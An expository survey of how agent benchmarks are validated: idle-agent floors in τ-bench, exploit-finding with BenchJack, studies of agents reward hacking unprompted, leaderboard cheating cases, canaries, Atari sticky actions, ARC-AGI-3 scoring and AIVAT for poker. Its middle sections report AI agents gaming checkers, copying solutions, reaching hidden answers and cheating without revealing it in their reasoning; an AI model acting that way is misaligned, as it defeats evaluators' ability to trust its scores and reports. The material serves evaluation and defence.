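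*StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop, uses six scripted controls, ranging from one that does nothing to one that tries every reward loophole its builders had closed. One script ships everything without making any decisions. It typically earns 65% of the best script's score, which might look respectable on a leaderboard without the comparison. The builders therefore set the pass mark midway between the scores of the two best honest scripts, and the ship-everything script never passes. Other fields need their own controls, such as memorised button presses in Atari games or randomly chosen shares in trading.

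### Correcting a score for its floor

Suppose an agent has the skill for a share g of the tasks and on the rest does no better than the control, which scores b. Its expected score is then s = g + (1 − g) × b, and solving for g gives

g = (s − b) / (1 − b)

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests agents on labelling large datasets, rescales its results before averaging them over tasks. The rescaled score is the share of the gap between the floor (the score for uninformative answers) and a perfect score that the agent closes. The paper also replaces missing answers with uninformative ones, so an agent that delivers nothing gets exactly zero.

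The 50 airline tasks in τ-bench need such a correction. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of them, or 38%. In those 19 tasks, the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right response leaves the database unchanged, as doing nothing also does. The idle agent's pass@k and pass^k are both 38% for every k, so it is perfectly reliable by the measures of the previous section. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% on the 50 tasks. Its corrected score is (0.54 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 26%.

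But on the same leaderboard, at least seven of the fourteen entries scored below 38%. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 30% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%, which the formula converts to −13% and −45%. GPT-5 is clearly not less skilled than an empty program. The negative values arise because the formula assumes that an agent does nothing on tasks it lacks the skill to solve, whereas a real agent usually does something, and on a task that calls for a refusal this can turn a pass into a failure.

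Two invented agents with the same score show how far off the correction can be:

| Agent | Refusal tasks passed (of 19) | Other tasks passed (of 31) | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| Cautious | 19 | 8 | 54% | 26% |
| Eager | 4 | 23 | 54% | 26% |

The cautious agent's 26% is exactly its success rate on the 31 tasks that require action. The eager agent passes 74% of them. Subtracting the floor also gives no credit for a real skill, because an agent that looks up the booking, applies the fare rules and politely declines passes the same 19 tasks as the idle agent. It is better to report the two groups of tasks separately, or to have the checker require something that only a proper refusal would contain.

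### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The do-nothing result was part of a wider audit in July 2025. Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested), outcome validity (a positive score means the agent did the task), and reporting. They applied it to ten open benchmarks and found faults in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in reporting in all ten. Only GAIA had published a result for anything resembling a trivial agent, in its case a search engine.

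Distinguishing the two kinds of validity helps a builder decide whether to repair the task or the checker, but the two can overlap. Zhu and colleagues use the idle airline agent as an example of a failure of task validity, because it passes without knowing any ticketing rules. They also count its passing as a failure of outcome validity in τ-bench, because the checker accepts an end state that takes no work to reach.

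| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An untouched database can count as success | An idle agent scores 38% |
| τ-bench, retail | The same | An idle agent scores 6% |
| τ-bench, airline | The checker ignores surplus text in an answer | An agent that outputs all the data scores 40% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can reach the tests | An agent built to exploit this scores 100% |
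| KernelBench | The tests cover too few kinds of input | Programs written by an AI system scored about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites had changed since release | A leading open agent scored 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent without the skill could score, but they don't measure how much any real agent's score was inflated. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are errors in the scores of real systems, and the OSWorld error made an agent look worse than it was.

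Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) released corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks after finding contradictory booking policies and vague instructions. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced a new version, *𝜏³-Bench*, with fixes that came largely from outside audits. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. However, the airline's written policy stayed the same, and some of its ambiguities now have contradictory answers. For example, two tasks depend on whether a customer with a basic ticket may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, and the revised answer key allows this in one task but forbids it in the other.

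Ambiguities like these can hide an agent's skill. Cao identified seven airline tasks in the earlier τ²-bench where the policy supports more than one reading and the checker accepts only one. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at those tasks and 64.5% at the rest. Leaving out the seven tasks raised GPT-5's overall score by 4.5 points, but those of the weaker Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 by less than one point.

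It is less clear that the repairs have dealt with idle agents. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring rules in the releases of October 2025 and March 2026. Only 40 of the 114 newer retail tasks include statements about the conversation for a language model to verify. Scores on the airline tasks still depend on the final database and any required outputs, so an idle agent should still pass an airline task that requires no output and no change to the database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 original retail tasks, close to the 6% that Zhu and colleagues reported.

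Repairs to another benchmark changed agents' scores much more than their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. Some newer benchmarks include controls from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows the checklist and compares its agents with a baseline that only tunes the settings of an existing method, so that routine tuning isn't mistaken for discovery.

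### BenchJack

An idle agent gets only the points that a benchmark awards for doing nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an agent could score by actively avoiding the work. It introduces BenchJack, an automated auditor that runs on a coding agent. BenchJack maps how a benchmark's tasks, agent and checker interact, looks for flaws, and then builds and tests an exploit meant to score as high as possible without solving anything. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

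The search for flaws follows a list of eight types, which the researchers compiled from past incidents:

- the agent and the checker share an environment
- the agent can reach the answers
- the checker executes material that the agent supplied
- text from the agent can sway a language model acting as judge
- the checker matches text too loosely
- the scoring rules have gaps
- the checker trusts outputs that the agent could have altered
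- the agent has permissions it doesn't need

In results reported in May 2026, BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks in software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other areas, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of quite different tasks, where it scored below 90%. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw affecting every task was enough to compromise a whole benchmark.

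The researchers then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The repairs blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four benchmarks ended up with less than half their original rate of exploitable tasks. The other six had weaknesses in their basic design that code patches didn't remove, such as running the agent and the checker in the same process. On the four sounder benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger auditor might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests stating such a result as a budget, so that a benchmark counts as secure if an agent told to cheat can't break it by spending, say, $10,000.

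BenchJack was looking for shortcuts and could study the benchmark's code in advance, whereas an ordinary agent is simply told to complete a task. Separate experiments are needed to test whether an ordinary agent would look for a shortcut, or take one that it came across.

### Whether agents take shortcuts unprompted

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models office-like data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or using information meant for the checker. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A hidden checker decided whether the result was correct, and a separate set of rules searched the logs for exploits, so a run could be both correct and exploitative. A manual check of 100 runs found that the rules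 had wrongly flagged 3 of 50 and missed no exploits in the other 50.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. This fits the idea that training on rewards encourages exploits, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The samples are also small. If every task in a multi-task chain counts separately, each model attempted 180 tasks, so V3 had 1 exploit and R1-Zero had 25.

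Thaman also closed off some of the shortcuts, for instance by restricting which files the agents could reach. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so they didn't need the shortcuts to succeed on these tasks. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

The rates were far higher in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, August 2026), which asked seven agents to improve a program that makes predictions from a table of data. The agents could see their score on a public test set, but not on a hidden one. In the first type of task, the training data and the public test set contained records from the same sources, so an agent could look up part of the answer. In the second, the public test records had near-copies in the training data. The hidden set had neither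 overlap. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so any public score reliably above 50% had to come from fitting those particular labels. Like shuffling the list of leases in section 1, this design changes the test but leaves honest skill as useful as before.

Two language models that could see the hidden scores judged each run, and on average they labelled 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50.0% for GPT-5.4 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5. Over half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and the rate among the rest was 46.8%. A judge from a model family not under test labelled a similar share of all runs as reward hacking, 59.5%. The agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with shared sources and 72.5% with near-copies, but only 16.3% with coin-flip labels.

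Half the runs included a rule in the prompt that stressed validity and warned against these kinds of leakage. With the rule, reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0%, a reduction of 6.2 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5). Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points, four models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

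It is debatable whether all of this counts as reward hacking. Without the validity rule, the prompt asked for the best public score and didn't forbid exploiting shared sources. A company forecasting sales to its existing customers would want a model that remembers each customer. This objection is weaker for the runs with the validity rule, where the rate was still 54%. The two experiments also gave agents different incentives to cheat. An honest agent could get full marks on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, whereas no honest method could match the shortcut's public score on BaitBench's prediction tasks. The models differed too, so the gap between 13.9% and 76.1% doesn't show that agents have become less honest.

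Official testers have seen the same behaviour in ordinary evaluations. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cybersecurity tests in which it hadn't prompted any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, every model tried at least once. The models' written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cases. In Thaman's experiment, by contrast, 72% of exploit runs contained an explicit justification.

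### Whether a published score came from a loophole

To show that a loophole inflated a particular score, someone has to examine the runs behind it, because a loophole may go unused and an attempt to cheat may fail. Wang and colleagues cite the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a published score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

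Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes problems with three agents. The benchmark's team removed OB-1, whose developer had stored solutions inside it, and Pilot, which included the benchmark's tests. Pilot's developer said this was an accident. The third agent, ForgeCode, had fetched a solution from the internet in some runs, and the team rescored those runs to zero. The team treats the first two cases as cheating by the developer and ForgeCode's as reward hacking by the agent. It now requires a trajectory for every passing run, and a language model reviews every trajectory.

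Confirmed cases of cheating can be rare even on a benchmark that is almost completely exploitable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs in late 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, where BenchJack could later pass nearly every task, CAISI found that agents succeeded by copying solutions in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the checker in 0.2%. The figure was 0.3% on the security benchmark Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws. These are lower bounds, because reviewers can miss cases, and they apply to the models and settings CAISI used. Newer models may find more exploits.

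Such reviews are possible only if the logs exist and outsiders can read them. CAISI notes that after researchers discovered that agents could find answers in SWE-bench's version history, they could use the public logs to check which leaderboard results this had affected. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose planting canaries, random values hidden in parts of the environment that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has accessed something it shouldn't have, and the tester should not trust that score. If no canary appears, that is weaker evidence that the agent was honest, since it may have used a loophole that nobody thought to mark.

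## Video games and puzzle games

In the 2010s, researchers who tested agents on Atari games added a little randomness to the games so that agents could not succeed by repeating a memorised solution. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, contains no randomness. Its builders rely instead on games that the agent has never seen and a score that counts every action.

### The Brute

The Arcade Learning Environment, a test platform from 2013, lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 console. The program receives the screen image, chooses joystick actions and collects points. In almost all the games, play starts from the same state every time and the same actions always lead to the same result. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, an agent can therefore score well with an open-loop policy, a fixed list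 of actions played regardless of what is on the screen. Researchers wanted to measure skill with a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action in response to the screen.

Some of the paper's authors had built an agent called the Brute to exploit the lack of randomness. It works like this:

1. The Brute records every sequence of actions and screens so far as a branching tree. Two games that begin with the same actions share a branch until the actions differ.
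2. It notes the points that each action earned. One try is enough, because the same action at the same place in the tree will always have the same result.
3. Working backwards from the tips of the tree, it calculates the best total it can reach from each place.
4. It replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action that may open up a better branch.

In an early comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues ran it again on five games, with about nine days of play in each. It came first in two, Asterix and Space Invaders. In Freeway, it scored about 1 point, while the learning agents scored 32.

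### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers first tried to discourage memorisation with random starts. The agent either does nothing for a random number of steps before play begins or takes over at a random point in a game that a person has played. Neither method stops the Brute, because everything after the start is still deterministic. If the agent waits for between 0 and 30 steps, there are only 31 possible openings, and the Brute can memorise a script for each. Starting from human play also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that joins a game of Pong late can't reach the usual 21 points.

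Sticky actions add randomness all the way through. At each step t the agent chooses an action a, and the environment carries out

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, or the previous action again with probability ς

Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25, so a new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time and within two steps 94% of the time. An agent that watches the screen can usually adjust to this short delay. But a script that changes its action 20 times has only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of making every change on time. After one late change, the game may be in a state where the rest of the script no longer works.

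They then retrained each agent with sticky actions and repeated the five-game experiment. The table compares the Brute with two learning agents, DQN and Sarsa. DQN is a neural network that learns from the screen image, and Sarsa is a simpler method that uses a hand-designed description of the screen. Each cell gives the average score without sticky actions, then with them.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
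|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games it had won. DQN never lost more than 11%. Sarsa lost up to 19% even though it reacts to the screen, so a modest fall is not a sign of memorisation. Sticky actions delay some button presses, which makes a game somewhat harder for any player. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, turns on sticky actions by default. In its tests, they usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

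A tester can also add the randomness after training. In a 2015 experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce, agents trained without randomness did much worse once testers introduced a little. Agents trained with randomness scored lower in the unmodified games but coped better with disturbances. A large drop in score on this test therefore shows that the finished agent depended on the lack of randomness, but not that the learning method couldn't produce a better agent.

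Sticky actions work on the same principle as shuffling the list of leases in section 1, but they disrupt only tricks that need exact timing. In some Atari games, an agent can also score points by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the aim of the game. If the loop still works when a button press is late, sticky actions won't expose it.

### Puzzle games with unknown rules

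In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it must learn by acting what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds the test, describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for an annual competition. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt.

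Memorisation would also work perfectly on the public games, as the foundation showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human play. The foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. An agent has no recording to replay on a hidden game. It also can't build up a script over millions of frames as the Brute did, because every exploratory action lowers its score.

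The foundation uses random play to look for levels that an agent could win by accident. A random player first takes up to 50,000 steps and should not win any level. It then takes up to 1,000,000 steps and should not win any level after the first. Another program maps each level as a graph of game states linked by actions, and uses the graph to calculate the probability that a random player wins, or at least limits on that probability. The foundation's threshold for this probability is 1 in 10,000.

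The paper's own example doesn't meet this threshold. On the first level of the public game ls20, a random player wins 1 time in 355, about 28 times the maximum rate. The foundation accepts occasional lucky wins on first levels because they serve as tutorials.

The threshold also provides little information about searches that have some guidance. In a preview competition with three hidden games in the summer of 2025, the winner, a small neural network from Tufa Labs, learned which actions were likely to change the picture and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a graph of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%. The foundation describes both as searches that tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance.

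### How the score works

Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent used. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their action counts and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. The agent's score for the level is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

or zero if it doesn't complete the level. When the baseline is 10 actions and the agent uses 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%. The squaring makes inefficiency expensive, so that taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% of the credit instead of 50%.

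In official tests, though, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The agent in this example would have to stop after 50 actions and score zero. An agent that completes a level within the limit scores at least about 4%.

The cap of 1.15 prevents one very short solution from dominating the average. The paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, so the maximum is 132%. Each level's weight equals its number. The game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, but it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

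Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | h/a | Level score | Weight × level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.25, capped at 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 250, not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.38 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 7.38/15, or 49%. (With a maximum of 115% for level 1, it would score 48%.) The four completed levels carry 10 of the 15 units of weight, so the game's score can't exceed 67%. An agent that finished the same four levels in half the human number of actions would have a weighted average of 88%, but the limit would reduce its score to 67%.

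### What action efficiency captures and misses

Counting actions works well against blind search. An agent that tries everything may eventually win, but by then it has lost all credit for winning or reached the action limit. Actions the agent takes to learn the rules also lower its score, as do those it takes to apply them.

An agent that clicks on an odd-looking cell for no good reason and wins in 8 actions still gets full credit, just as a skilful agent would. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken also favours erratic agents. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and two agents both average 20. The steady one always takes 20 and scores 25%. The erratic one takes 10 actions half the time and 30 the other half, scoring 100% and 11%, or 56% on average. More runs would measure this advantage more precisely but would not remove it.

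The sequence of levels protects better against luck. An agent with a 10% chance of guessing its way through each level would get through five in a row only once in 100,000 games. A lucky win on the first level alone earns at most a fifteenth of the score for a five-level game. Low scores are therefore much easier to get by luck than high ones. The best score at launch was 0.5%, which an agent could reach over 55 five-level games by completing about four first levels at human speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared recorded runs with a written strategy for each game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) cites its finding that some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that helped them later.

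The score counts only moves that reach the game, not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries. Some of Rodionov's agents take advantage of this by writing a program that imitates the game, checking it against the screens recorded so far, and trying out plans in it before making a real move. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the version that had to do all this completed every public level at about 99% efficiency. A version that only had to keep a written description of the rules, but could still write code, also completed every level at the highest effort setting, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

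An agent can write its own copy of a game and plan its moves there, but whether this should count as skill is debatable. The copy is useful only if the agent has worked out the rules correctly, which is most of what the test is meant to measure. But once the rules are right, the agent can search the copy by brute force instead of using insight and get the same score. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

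In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) object that counting actions discourages worthwhile experiments. Their 70 text-based games limit the steps per level but don't reward an agent for using fewer. Many also have a sandbox where the agent can experiment without using its steps. To check that winning depends on discovering the rules, they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, with no hints about strategy. It won 69 games with the rules and 18 without them. On levels that both Gemini and humans completed, Gemini took 46 steps on average and humans took 49, so an efficiency score would hardly have distinguished them.

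### From under 1% to 100%

The official leaderboard uses the semi-private games. Its standard setup gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and the model has to write anything it will need later in visible notes. In September 2026, ARC Prize also began reporting results from a second setup, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features supplied by the model's developer. The December figures in the table are ARC Prize's results of 4 December, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

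| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's 30.2% as the highest score at the time. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra had doubled it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Lucky guesses can't explain that result across so many levels. The run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses. Small differences near the top mean little, because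 failing one game out of 55 lowers the score by 1.8 points.

The choice of setup can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 4 Argon is about 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup, but gains 48 points from the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why. The standard setup at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A score of 100% is far above average human play because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed that level.

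ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairest comparison between developers, and argues that a truly general system should manage with its own notes. But a low score in that setup can't show that a model is unable to learn new games, because the model may have learned the rules and then lost them. The format in which the model receives the screen also affects its score. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the official setup's grid of numbers with an image, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%. Their full scaffold, which also lets the model look back at any earlier screen, raised it to 99%. ARC Prize had concluded at launch that neither perception nor format was limiting models, mainly because one model with a custom scaffold had done well on a single game.

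Results on public games need more caution than leaderboard results. Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training may have included them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, so the total includes some luck. The annual competition is stricter because entries run without internet access on limited hardware. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with a guided search, won the competition with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an agent that tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and keeps a file of rejected guesses.

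Hidden games prevent an agent from memorising solutions, but its developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with earlier tests in the series. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt had not given the colour code. Testing an agent on unrelated games can help show whether its skill is more general. Battleday and colleagues tested Prime Agent, a scaffold for Claude Opus 5 that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, on their 20 hardest games. Prime Agent did no better than Opus 5 in a basic setup, though most of these results come from one run per game.

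## Poker: calculating how much of a result was chance

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, poker involves chance, because the deal is random and good players also randomise their bets. But the contents of the deck are known, so with one card to come and both players' cards in view, anyone can count how many of the remaining cards win the pot for each side. A tester can therefore calculate part of the luck in a hand and subtract it from the result, instead of playing enough hands for it to average out.

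### How many hands a small edge takes

Most of this research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players get two private cards each and share up to five face-up cards, with four rounds of betting. One complete deal is called a hand. Before it starts, one player must bet a fixed sum, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. Researchers reset both players' chips before every hand and report average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/hand. A strong professional wins about 50 mbb/hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

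A player can lose a whole stack, usually 100 or 200 big blinds, in a single hand, so luck can easily hide a professional's edge of 50 thousandths of a big blind (50 mbb) per hand. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a poker program play a million hands against itself. Its winnings had a standard deviation of about 13,000 mbb per hand, 260 times that edge. The formula in section 2 for comparing two agents applies here without its factor of 2, because only one average is uncertain. By that formula, it takes about 528,000 hands to detect an edge of 50 mbb per hand, and 13 million to detect an edge of 10.

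In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against Claudico, then a leading program. Claudico lost by more than 90 mbb/hand, a margin that professionals consider huge. But with the standard deviation above, the standard error after 80,000 hands is 46 mbb/hand, so the loss was only about two standard errors from zero. Burch and colleagues describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance.

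### Duplicate play

A simple remedy is to deal the same cards twice. In duplicate play, two agents play a hand, then swap seats and replay it with each other's cards. Suppose agent A holds two aces and wins 20 big blinds, and in the replay agent B holds the aces and wins 14. A's average is (20 − 14)/2, or 3 big blinds per hand, which reflects how much more A made from the same good cards.

Duplicate play needs no probabilities and no estimate of what a position is worth, so it works in any environment where the tester can repeat the random draws. But it removes only part of the luck. If A bluffs one time in three with a certain hand, it may happen to bluff when B is weak. The two games can also end at different points, so a lucky last card matters in only one of them. A player who remembers the first game knows the opponent's cards in the second, so the tester has to clear the agents' memories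 or give the swapped cards to a second pair of players.

### Subtracting the luck of a card

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, works on a single play of each hand. It goes like this:

1. Before looking at the results, the evaluator fixes a function u that estimates how much the player will win from any situation.
2. For each random event in the hand, the evaluator averages u over everything that could have happened, weighted by its probability. This is the expected value before the event.
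3. The luck of the event is the value of u after it minus the expected value before it.
4. The evaluator subtracts the luck of all the events from the player's actual result.

In symbols,

corrected result = actual result − Σ [u(after the event) − expected u(before the event)]

Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a 100-chip pot, with one card to come and no more betting. The expected value before the card is 80 chips. If the wrong card comes, the value drops to 0, so the luck is 0 − 80 = −80. Subtracting that from the 0 chips the player collects gives a corrected result of 80. If the right card comes, the luck is 100 − 80 = 20 and the corrected result is 100 − 20 = 80, so the card doesn't affect the score.

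That works perfectly because u is exactly right. The table shows what happens to the same pot with worse estimates.

| Estimate u | Value after a winning card | Value after a losing card | Expected value before | Corrected result, win | Corrected result, loss | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
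| Rough | 60 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Backwards | 10 | 60 | 20 | 110 | −40 | 80 | 60 |

The average is 80 in every row. The luck of an event is a value of u minus the average of the same u, so it averages zero even if u is a poor estimate of value. This makes the estimator unbiased. A good estimate of value cancels most of the swings in the result, a rough one cancels some, and a backwards one adds to them.

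Errors in the probabilities, however, can bias the score. If the evaluator wrongly believes that the winning card comes 90% of the time but otherwise uses the exact values, the corrected result is 90 chips whether the player wins or loses. The score would look perfectly precise but be wrong by 10 chips.

### Lucky bluffs and hidden cards

Earlier methods, such as MIVAT, corrected for luck in the cards. Burch and colleagues extended the correction to the players' own random choices. If the evaluator has a program's full strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, the evaluator can treat the program's decisions like dealt cards. When a program that bluffs 30% of the time happens to bluff, the evaluator compares the value after the bluff with the average value over all the actions the program might have taken.

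AIVAT also averages over the program's private cards. The opponent can't see them, so the opponent would have acted the same way whichever cards the program held. The evaluator can therefore replace the single result with an average of the results for every hand the program could have held, weighting each hand by how likely the program was to take the same actions with it. The probabilities of the opponent's actions are the same for all of these hands, so they cancel out.

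AIVAT therefore needs the probabilities of the cards, the full strategy of at least one player, and a record of the hand that includes the opponent's private cards. It doesn't need the opponent's strategy, so the opponent can be a human or a language model. In a two-player game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so correcting the program's result also corrects the opponent's. The opponent's random choices remain as noise because nobody knows their probabilities.

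Each addition reduced the noise in the million hands of self-play. The last column shows how many hands are needed to detect an edge of 50 mbb/hand.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 12,981 mbb | 528,000 |
| Correcting for the cards (MIVAT) | 10,647 mbb | 355,000 |
| MIVAT, also averaging over private cards | 8,037 mbb | 203,000 |
| AIVAT | 4,048 mbb | 51,000 |

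This tenfold saving came from a crude estimate of value, which the researchers got by solving a much simplified version of the game that lumped most card situations together. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck, they had nearly exact values, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using one player's strategy. When the opponent instead called or raised at random, the values fitted the play less well and the reduction fell to 75%.

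### DeepStack and Pluribus

AIVAT soon became part of the evidence for two well-known poker programs. One of them, DeepStack, played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in a study published in 2017. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT worked even better for DeepStack than in the self-play experiments.

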